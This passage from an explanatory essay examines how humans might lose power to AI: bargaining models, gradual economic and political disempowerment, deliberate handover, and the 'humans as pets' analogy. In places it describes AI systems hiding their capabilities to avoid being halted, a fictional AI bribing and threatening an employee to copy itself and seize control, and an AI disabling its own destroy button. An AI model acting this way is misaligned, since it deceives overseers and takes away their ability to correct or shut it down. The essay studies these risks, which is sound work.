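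They differ most over whether that need will last. Thompson's tax calculation assumes that seized resources produce little without willing human workers. If robots could use those resources to earn the AI 5 a year, theft would be worth 55 to the patient AI, compared with 40 from taxes. Patience would then make theft *more* attractive. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution, but an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept payment.

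### Can people stay useful, or become cheap?

Several economists expect people to stay useful because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce $1,000 of drug research or $50 of bookkeeping in an hour, while a person can produce $1 of research or $20 of bookkeeping. The AI is better at both, but it would give up $1,000 of research for each hour it spent on bookkeeping, so it gains by hiring people to do the bookkeeping. Thompson gives this as a reason for a superintelligence to value human output.

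As Mohseni reports, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people might therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. His argument requires a limit on the total amount of AI, because an AI that could cheaply run another copy of itself would have no reason to hire a bookkeeper. The argument is more persuasive for a superintelligence held to a fixed amount of hardware, because its time would be scarce.

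Smith also recognises an exception. If energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to let people starve and use the energy to run more AI. The middle estimate for Colossus 2 is about 35 watts for each human equivalent, while a person's food supplies about 100 watts, but the estimates vary so widely that the comparison could go either way. Comparative advantage means that people will have something to sell, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. In Mohseni's terms, it shows only that independence is below 1, and people may need it to be below 0.8. An enforced limit on hardware would also help, because nobody could then use farmland to power additional AI.

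Another hope is that satisfying people will take so few of the AI's resources that it will hardly notice the loss. In a 2024 essay that Mohseni cites, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If resources became 100 times as productive in human hands, people could match their baseline with 1% of those resources. An AI with modest goals would gain little by taking that last 1%.

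Mohseni accepts much of this. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, they keep what they have, even though they no longer gain from the relationship. But he objects that an indifferent AI has no reason to leave people even 1% of resources just because it would lose little by doing so. His own model suggests that a little leverage could give it a reason. If people need only 1% of resources, it is enough for them to threaten to destroy slightly more than 1% of the AI's output. The outcome therefore depends on whether human needs shrink faster than human leverage does.

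People may also value being able to correct the AI, not just food and comfort. Mohseni finds that if they do, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals are modest, because correction could change those goals. More effective correction threatens them more, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it.

### Bargaining while people still have leverage

In the example of the two decades, humans could choose only peace or war. Mohseni adds a less drastic option, in which humans halt the AI's development and keep the present deal if they expect worse terms once the AI is stronger. Halting can waste gains that both sides could have shared, which an AI could avoid if it were able to bind itself to fair terms. But humans would have to bargain for that commitment, and they are more likely to get a good one while the AI still depends on them.

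People also have to know when to halt an AI, which brings back the problem of hidden information. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to hide its ability, provided that hiding is easy and hard to detect. Even a well-aligned one has this reason, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't show that its goals are bad. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

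People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with others. If ten countries can each supply the same chips, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however much the AI needs chips. They would have to act together to avoid this.

If only a few people control what the AI depends on, they may be the only ones who benefit. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population has this control and stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence reaches 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 even when independence is only 0.5. Mohseni gave them less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he removed those two disadvantages, they also needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

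## Could people give up control peacefully, by drift or by choice?

People could lose control through millions of separate decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it, without anyone deciding that AI should be in charge. They could also choose to put AI in charge because they expect it to govern better than they do. In either case, an AI would not need to be strong enough to take control by force, so limits on its scale might protect people less.

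### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the drift could happen. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

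Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's output goes to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn that money by working. If AI did the work, most wages would disappear and producers would have less reason to make what people want. Each company would have a reason to hand decisions to AI, because a company that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, so they would fall behind before the machines arrived.

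States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. That need is weaker in "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could give any government this kind of income. It could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

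Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Some ideas spread from person to person even though they do harm. But a belief that ruined the community holding it usually disappeared with it, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as "Sydney", a moody and occasionally hostile character. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

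### How losses spread, and who might stop them

One institution might protect people from another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Even successful protection can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

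Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may grow richer, which may hide the loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

The main academic objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios each change reinforces the next and nothing pushes the other way. Real societies contain movements, interest groups and conflict, and they react to what they expect, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their savings. Serious conflict over AI could therefore begin before AI has the abilities people fear, a break Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

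Jedlička's argument is stronger against a quiet drift than against a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the drift and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but resistance can fail, and a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals. If he is right, the drift might continue but no longer be peaceful.

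Limits on scale would slow the drift toward AI control more in the economy than in government. AI can replace a country's workers only if there is enough of it, so a cap on the world's total hardware would keep human labour valuable however clever the systems were. Capping a single system's hardware would do little, because other systems could do the work. But if every minister consulted the same AI adviser, it might shape the government's decisions while running on very little hardware.

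### What delegation looks like inside an AI company

AI research offers an unusually direct measure of how much work people delegate to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision.

The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count delegation alone as disempowerment. As long as Anthropic's staff can stop Claude's projects and do the work some other way, they have delegated a great deal without losing control of it.

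The figure is also rough, because Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. It measures the share of the work rather than the share of the important decisions, and choosing which model to build next may take little work but matter more than all the rest. The figure does show how quickly delegation can grow where it is worthwhile. A better warning sign would be how much of the work the staff could no longer do, or judge, without Claude.

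### Would owning capital protect people?

If wages disappeared, people might live off their investments. Suppose that people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and that the AI systems invest theirs for their own purposes. Suppose also that human wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10%.

| Years | Human wealth | AI-run wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
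| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 21% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 12% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 117.4 | 4% |

After 30 years, people are more than twice as rich, but their share of all wealth has fallen to about 12%. They could live very well if prices stayed the same, but if AI systems had bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, people could buy less of both than at the start.

The decline comes entirely from the gap between the two growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument in which there is no gap, because everyone has equally good AI investment advisers. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, and today's shares of wealth become permanent. Humanity as a whole would keep its half, but people who own nothing would have no way to catch up. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing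 AI weakens society's incentive to care about people and strengthens those who already hold power, so people who own nothing might also find it harder to get help.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) explains why human investors might earn less. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories and railways then grew much faster, and the people who built them often weren't landowners. Investors can't easily buy a share of everything new, because the fastest-growing businesses may be private or fund their growth from profits.

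Landlords had also been able to take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They didn't know this about factories, so they couldn't charge an industrialist everything the site was worth to him. Human investors would know even less about a business that AI systems had invented, so the AI systems would keep some of the gains and could reinvest them.

The essay adds that managers usually have more practical control than shareholders. People might therefore legally own most of the economy long after they stop directing it.

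All this assumes that some AI systems work for themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter argues that people would probably keep most of the capital if they could build aligned AI that was as competitive as those systems. It would be as if aristocrats who owned half the wealth in 1800 had also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. On this view, the AI's loyalty matters more than legal ownership of capital.

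Taxes could also protect people, as long as people still controlled the state that collected them. In the example, moving about 3% of AI-run wealth to people each year would keep the two shares equal. That is roughly a third of what the AI systems gain in a year, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against the tax and plenty of money to do it.

### What the aristocracy kept

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) introduced *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that losing relative power need not be a disaster. The aristocracy lost much of its influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing. Most other people ended up better off. He thinks peaceful trade could likewise benefit both people and AI systems, and that the interests of AI systems may count morally too.

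The nobles' history is less comforting than it sounds. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that the nobles' descendants were still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that kept their position. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and few of their descendants live off land today. In France and Russia, revolutionaries seized noble estates and killed many of their owners.

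David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In an interview by Wilbin, he notes that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

Even the aristocrats who stayed comfortable had advantages that humanity might lack. The new industrial economy kept producing food, houses and medicine because everyone in it needed them. An economy run by and for machines would mainly need electricity, metals and chips. Aristocrats could also join the industrialists by investing in railways or marrying into factory owners' families. Barnett suggests that people might join the AI systems by uploading their minds to computers, but nobody knows how to do that.

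Barnett expects the law to protect human property, as it protects retired people. But retired people can vote, and younger people expect to be old one day, while AI systems would never expect to become human. They might still respect human property if their own property depended on the same rules, but they could write rules that protected only theirs.

In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that "disempowerment" can describe both a world where people earn less than 1% of all income but live well and much worse outcomes. He is right that these are very different. But even the people who lived well would have lost the ability to decide their own future, so they could not make sure that they kept living well.

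### Handing over on purpose

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, including how to divide the resources of space, deal with threats to civilisation and manage the risks of superintelligence itself. The research organisation Forethought published the essay as a guest post by a utilitarian blogger, so it isn't Forethought's official position.

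The AI systems that took over would have to keep examining moral arguments and change their values when they found good reasons to. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want AI that fixes today's moral beliefs for ever, because nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours is probably no exception. AI that only pursues profit would be no better. The essay sets six conditions:

- Alignment. People need strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from its behaviour when it could get away with misbehaving or from methods that reveal its motives.
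- Skill in philosophy. It should want to find the right answers to moral questions and be good at it, perhaps better than the best humans in the judgement of professional philosophers.
- Openness. It must stay willing to revise its values.
- Coherence. Its preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, which isn't yet true of AI models.
- Intelligence. It should take over most decisions only after it has shown immense superiority.
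- A record. It should first do well at less important jobs, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising people on the most important decisions.

People could give up control gradually, as AI systems gained votes and property and came to outnumber them. Groups that disagreed might also make a deal to let AI decide, each expecting it to side with them. People could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

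Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI could be more virtuous than people, make better decisions and act faster in a crisis. He argues that taking advice from such an AI wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore moral advice they disliked. He compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

But Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the result of the game shows whose move was better. Moral disputes have no such result. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether adding more happy people makes the world better, so there is no agreed answer to test an AI against. Asking philosophers to judge would show which AI they found convincing, but that AI could still be wrong.

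A handover would also give companies and governments a reason to shape the AI's values in their own favour. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building the AI through an international project, or requiring models from several companies to agree on a plan. But the models' agreement would be weaker evidence for the plan than it seemed if they had learned from much the same text and shared its errors.

Consent is the hardest problem for the proposal. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to be most useful where people would reject its advice, so people would be agreeing to decisions they would refuse if they considered each one separately. As the essay says, people accept something similar when they leave the future to their descendants, but they have no alternative there.

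In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how legal and political rights for AI could go wrong. Robots become friends and colleagues, gain legal rights and win elections, and at first many people benefit. Robots then become the majority of consumers and voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they gradually replace farms, and most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that AI chosen for its morals wouldn't let this happen, but that depends on how well people could check those morals before the vote.

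Some people would welcome succession by AI under much looser conditions. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett is happy to give even unaligned AI systems legal standing and some control over the future, just as he would give both to children who don't share his exact values. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI systems the autonomy they ask for, including ownership of themselves. But children grow up over many years among people whose needs they share, while a company could produce a million fully developed AI systems overnight.

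A commenter in the LessWrong discussion called Barnett's attitude "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". If people change their values to favour whoever ends up in charge, they will approve of any outcome, even a terrible one. AI interests may still matter, but supporters of succession need some standard that a successor could fail to meet, such as the one Bentham's Bulldog provides.

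*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says that a planned succession from humans to AI need not mean doom, but that a good outcome would be extremely hard to achieve, especially if people lost control by accident. A deliberate handover at least lets people set conditions.

### Why some transfers of power stayed peaceful

Britain extended the vote in stages. The first major reform came in 1832, after riots in several cities, and women did not gain the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* attributes such gains to workers' ability to act together, first for rights at work and then for political rights. Governments needed these workers in their jobs and, during the First World War, as soldiers too. In 1918 a single reform raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

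The old elite could accept this partly because it took almost a century. After each stage, property owners could see that the new voters had not taken everything they owned. The new voters also wanted much the same things as the old ones, such as secure homes and better wages.

Where the old rulers didn't accept the change, it was neither peaceful nor permanent. In 1870, the United States banned racial restrictions on voting. White Southerners then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black Southerners from voting, and Congress did not effectively restore their voting rights until 1965.

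When Britain accepted American primacy, power passed from one state to another. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. In 1922 it accepted a battle fleet no larger than the American one. No British government decided to hand over world leadership, so the transfer was closer to drift than to choice.

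Britain gave way because it had more to lose than to gain by fighting. It could hardly have defended Canada, it traded heavily with the United States, and it was more worried about Germany. American power didn't threaten Britain's independence. Britain could also judge American intentions from elections, newspapers and a century of dealings. It trusted Germany much less, and the two countries went to war in 1914.

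AI would meet few of these conditions. Its needs might differ from ours, and people can't yet read its intentions with much confidence. The number of voters could also grow much faster. By the middle estimate, the Colossus 2 data centre could run 22 million copies of an AI model, about as many as there were British voters after the 1918 reform. If each copy had a vote, the data centre's owner could create a majority within hours.

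Workers gained the vote because rulers needed them. Under the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rulers would need AI systems instead, so workers could lose that power.

### A handover that only some accept

An AI could also come to power with the support of some people and against the will of others. In another of their scenarios, Critch and Tsimerman imagine that society allows highly capable general AI to affect only people who have consented. Companies keep such systems in special facilities, where the systems run businesses by instructing human employees. Less capable AI works freely in public. One of these less capable systems, which runs a social media service, bribes and frightens an employee into copying a general AI for it. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

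More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept the AI systems as a government. Some want to be on the winning side, and staff at the company that built the robots know what they can do. A world war follows between people who accept the new government and people who don't, and the supporters win with AI on their side. The survivors live pleasantly until the AI systems have built an economy that no longer needs humans. The systems then use the survivors as raw material.

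The scenario is a story with no probabilities attached, and it begins with a theft, but the split it describes could also follow a handover that began lawfully. People whose incomes or safety depended on the AI would have reasons to support it, as would people who thought AI rule was morally right. Others would see the handover as surrender. A majority in one country could also vote for AI rule and frighten its neighbours, who had no vote. The AI might then need only to lead one side of a human war, as Cortés did.

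### What a real handover would require

Handing over control would first require informed consent. People would need to know which powers they were giving up and what would happen if they refused, and they would have to be free to refuse. An AI seeking control couldn't be their main source of advice, given how easily AI out-persuaded trained debaters. Drift fails this test because nobody asks people whether they agree. Even a careful vote would leave a losing minority, which would need guarantees strong enough to make accepting the result better than fighting it.

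People would also need evidence that the AI can be trusted, and that evidence would have to come from something other than the AI itself. Bentham's Bulldog would accept either consistently good behaviour or methods that reveal an AI's motives. But good behaviour is weak evidence if, as Karnofsky fears, an AI might behave well only until it had power. Handing over a lot of control would be a gamble until people have reliable methods for revealing an AI's motives.

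Handing over control in stages would limit what people could lose at each step. They might begin with decisions whose results appear quickly and are easy to undo, such as bus timetables, and hand over courts or weapons last, if at all. They should also choose the tests for each stage in advance. Otherwise competition may determine how quickly they give up control, as it can when companies delegate research to AI.

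Finally, people would need a way to take back control. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for this, similar to a constitutional convention, in case the handover came too early. An AI's promise to respect that process would be unenforceable, like any promise by a party that has grown too strong to punish. The process would work only if people kept the means to use it, including off-switches, independent courts and enough trained staff. For example, a country that handed its electricity grid to an AI would have to keep employing engineers who could run the grid by hand, even if nobody had needed them for decades.

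## Would humans be kept like pets, and would that be acceptable?

If a country's engineers forgot how to run the power grid, the country would depend on its AI much as a dog depends on its owner. Writers made this comparison long before computers existed, and they have meant quite different things by it.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would evolve until people were to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thought people would probably be better off that way than in their present "wild" state. He reasoned that the machines would be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Yet he ended by calling for war to the death against all machines. The letter is partly a joke about Darwin's theory,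 so it is hard to tell how much of it he believed.

The best-known version of the pet comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article. In context, the remark is a warning about dependence. The article describes experts who expected governments to leave economic and military planning to computers for the sake of speed and cost. When Darrach asked why people couldn't unplug a machine that got out of hand, Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply.

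Minsky later complained that Darrach had misquoted him, most famously on the forecast that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years. It is unclear whether he also disowned the line about pets. The article is careless, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". American Heritage (2001) gives a different version, dated 1967, in which Minsky says that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls a former associate's advice about Minsky's outrageous remarks: "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." The exact words are therefore doubtful, though the idea fits the rest of what Darrach reported.

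Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cheerful. When Omni magazine asked him in 1987 whether robots could be friends of people, he thought they could. He imagined a time "when we will be to robots as dogs are to humans", according to *Claude Elwood Shannon*, a page of his quotations. *Profile of Claude Shannon*, by his interviewer, Liversidge (1987), describes a playful man who built useless gadgets for fun. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls the remark a warning in its headline and a picture of mutual love in its text. The text is closer to the original exchange, because the question was about friendship, but Shannon didn't mention love. He also doubted that machines "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

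In March 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered whether people would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he had decided that clever machines would look after us as family pets, and he found this reassuring. He said he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated.

Butler was thinking of working animals, whose owners need them. In Minsky's analogy, humans are pets that survive by luck, while in Shannon's and Wozniak's they are dogs whose owners are fond of them.

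### Comfortable and powerless

A pet's life combines four things that don't have to go together:

- Dependence. A dog can't open the cupboard where its food is. People would be in that position if AI ran the farms and power stations and nobody else knew how.
- Care. The owner feeds the dog and takes it to the vet.
- Control over movement and reproduction. The owner decides when the dog goes out, whether it has puppies and with which mate.
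- No say in the rules. A dog can influence its owner by whining, but it can't change who makes the decisions.

Dependence and care are part of most good human lives. Anyone who lives in a city depends on strangers for food. People kept like pets would mind the control and the lack of any say, not the dependence itself. A measure of welfare might not capture either problem.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that would. They want AI systems to protect people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, without having to guess which goals people actually have. If *C* is a person's chance of achieving a particular goal, reduced if she has to wait for it, then her power in bits is

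log2(the sum of *C*^2 over all her possible goals)

Squaring makes a reliable option count for more than a doubtful one. Someone who is certain to get whichever of *k* outcomes she chooses has log2(*k*) bits of power. Eight outcomes give her 3 bits, and a single outcome gives her zero, even if it is a pleasant one.

Choices in unrelated parts of life add up. The table compares three people using invented numbers, and assumes that each is sure to get any option she chooses.

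| | Worker today | Human pet | Person under a permissive AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to live | 8 (3 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1,024 (10 bits) |
| Occupations | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 64 (6 bits) |
| Having children or not | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) | 2 (1 bit) |
| Ways to spend the evening | 4 (2 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 16 (4 bits) |
| Total power | 8 bits | 1 bit | 21 bits |
| Number of different lives she could lead | 256 | 2 | About 2.1 million |
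| Welfare out of 10 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The pet is better off than the worker but has almost no power. If we looked only at health, comfort and reported happiness, we would conclude that a worker's life improved when she became a pet.

Real lives would be much harder to score, because somebody has to decide which goals count as different. Splitting "live in London" into a thousand addresses adds bits to a person's score without giving them much more of value. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead an AI system to overestimate how much power people have.

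Their measure also assumes that the AI will go on behaving as expected. The person in the last column has 21 bits of power even if the ruler could take away all her choices tomorrow, provided that it won't. If there were a 10% chance that it would, her power would fall by only about 0.3 bits. To discourage dependence on the AI, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might one day start acting at random, or even minimising human power.

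### Why an AI might keep people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AI systems with such instincts to want to keep them, because they wouldn't want us to die.

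If it worked, this would be the most dependable reason for an AI to keep people, since they wouldn't have to stay useful or interesting. But Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do it. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants, and nothing in the way companies train AI resembles that. A baby also has very little control over its mother, since it can get milk by crying but can't decide where the family lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

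An AI might also need people to work for it, as Butler expected. In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI with no concern for people shares resources with them only while it depends on them enough.

A superintelligence might find people interesting. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, asked why a superintelligence would bother to play games with us. Its developers might have built in a wish to play, or it might have begun as a copy of a human brain and kept some human tastes. It might also be curious about people, because we would be the most advanced general intelligences on the planet apart from AI. Our behaviour might be as hard for it to predict in detail as the behaviour of much simpler animals is for us.

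Curiosity is a poor guarantee of good treatment, though. Isaksen and colleagues discuss a theory that a curious system looks for whatever it can learn from fastest, usually something it has only partly mastered. By that theory, people would bore an AI once it understood them. Scientists have also satisfied much of their curiosity about animals by cutting them open. People throw sticks for dogs, but their games with animals also include bullfighting and hunting. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that games of domination would be a significant risk to humanity.

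Caution could be another reason to keep humans. Extinction is permanent, so an AI that wasn't sure whether it would want people later would have a reason to keep some. It might also worry that a more powerful AI would one day judge it by how it had treated weaker beings. But a few thousand people might be enough for either purpose, and frozen embryos might be enough to preserve the option of having people later.

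Keeping everyone fed would take relatively little energy but a lot of land. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people need about 0.8 trillion watts of food energy, roughly 4% of the energy humanity now uses. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 200,000 times as much energy as people need from food. However, crops capture very little of that light, and farms and pasture cover about a third of the world's land. An AI confined to the Earth could use that land for solar panels instead.

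Keeping people would take only a tiny share of the resources of an AI that could build across the solar system, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. It would take a larger share of a limited superintelligence's resources, but that AI would also be more likely to need people.

None of these reasons requires the AI to keep people as they are now. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection to the hope that AI will want us for company. An AI might well like something that humans provide, such as conversation. But humans are unlikely to be the best possible source of it, and a sufficiently capable AI could design something it liked better.

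### Dogs, foxes and horses

People did much the same to wolves when they turned them into dogs over thousands of years. Dogs are tamer than wolves and have smaller brains than wolves of the same size. Breeders later selected for looks as well. Many pugs struggle to breathe, and vets deliver most bulldog puppies by caesarean because their heads are so large.

Selective breeding can tame animals quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, using only the tamest of each generation as parents. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, whining for attention and licking people as dogs do. Breeding humans the same way for ten generations would take about 250 years, but an AI that could edit genes could do it faster.

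Domestication has been a great success for dogs in terms of numbers, since there are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. Humans might likewise survive in large numbers as pets of AI, but the AI would decide what humanity became.

Working horses show what can happen to animals when people no longer need their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter, though no one set out to get rid of horses.

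The economic historian Gregory Clark notes that there was always a wage at which Britain's horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Comparative advantage could likewise leave people with work that pays too little to live on.

Affection did save some horses. The United States has nearly 7 million today, about a quarter of the number in 1915, and most of their owners keep them for riding and sport. Today's horses probably have easier lives than the ones that pulled ploughs and coal carts, but this did not help the millions that were never replaced.

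People have advantages that horses lacked. They can own the machines that replace them, vote for governments that tax those machines, and see the problem coming, and no one else decides how many children they have. These advantages last only as long as people keep control, so what happened to horses is a better guide to what will happen after people hand over control than before.

As long as a limited superintelligence kept people for their work, they would be more like Butler's horses than Wozniak's dog.

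### A kind master is still a master

Suppose that Hinton's idea worked and the AI did care. Most research on friendly AI would count that as success. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that it would still be a disaster, because people would no longer be free. His argument applies Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which Bales also uses:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them. It isn't enough that nobody happens to be stopping them from doing what they want.
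2. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests, as the other sees them.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices in this way, and people couldn't stop it.
4. So it would dominate people, however kindly it treated them.

A dog whose owner lets it run all over the house is in the same position. The owner can shut the door at any time.

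Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still dominate us even if it interfered only when it was good for us, just as a benevolent dictator does. In Pettit's theory, a government can use power over its citizens without dominating them only if they can challenge its decisions and it has to give way when it fails to convince them, with overthrow as the final check.

Perhaps the AI could act as a civil service, asking people what they want and carrying out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can obviously be a useful tool. But a superintelligence that could get around any limit on its power would listen to people only because it chose to.

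The hardest case for him is an AI that is certain never to turn against people because it will never want to. He admits that this case tests the limits of ideas about freedom, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, its design would have to make it *unable* to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives forever would also be risky, since its idea of what is good for people might slowly drift away from theirs.

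Sparrow's last test, also from Pettit, is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew their way of life depended on an AI's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it. They would also find it harder to plan, because they would keep wondering how it would react. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

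A common objection to Pettit's theory is that it makes freedom impossible. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a person's neighbours could always band together and enslave them, so by Pettit's standard no one is ever free. The objection is weaker against Sparrow than against Pettit. Neighbours would have to persuade one another, and any of them could refuse or warn the victim. A single AI, or a million copies that shared its aims, wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

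Sparrow's third premise is more open to doubt. He takes it from the literature on superintelligence, which he says treats it as "an article of faith". A superintelligence wouldn't dominate people if they could really switch it off and it couldn't talk them out of doing so. Limits on hardware and physical reach therefore matter to his argument, even if they leave the AI far cleverer than any human.

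Even an AI that aims to protect human power might disable its off-switch. Heitzig and Potham analysed a simple case in which such an AI can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most versions it disabled the destroy button, because permanently losing its help would leave people less able to achieve their goals. It left the pause button working unless people seemed too likely to press either button or relied too heavily on its help. So an AI built to empower people could become a ruler they were unable to remove.

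### How different would that be from life now?

Most people already have very little political power. In an election with 30 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so an individual who lost their vote would lose almost no power. Billions of people live in countries without free elections, and an AI might rule them less harshly than their current governments do.

But voters can do things together that none of them can do alone. Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could also be applied to groups with shared goals. If 30 million people can choose between two governments, they have one bit of power as a group. They would have none under an AI they couldn't remove. One bit is much less than the 21 in the table, but people can use it to defend the other choices when a government tries to take them away.

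Sparrow points out that many women and employees already know what it is like to depend on someone who can make trouble for them whenever he likes. The fact that domination is common today hardly justifies making it universal and permanent. A superintelligent AI also might not share the limits of human tyrants, who grow old and die and need soldiers willing to obey them.

Personal freedom might well increase under AI rule. The person in the table's last column can lead about 8,000 times as many different lives as the worker. Someone who spends most of her waking hours in a job she dislikes might gladly accept AI rule in exchange for that freedom. Sparrow would say she was still a slave, because the AI could take the freedom away.

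He is right that she lacks something important, but she is still better off than the pet with one bit of power. If she chose her own work, home and family for eighty years, those choices were worth having even though something could have prevented them. Domination is one way a life can go badly, and people may reasonably accept some of it to escape others, such as poverty or disease.

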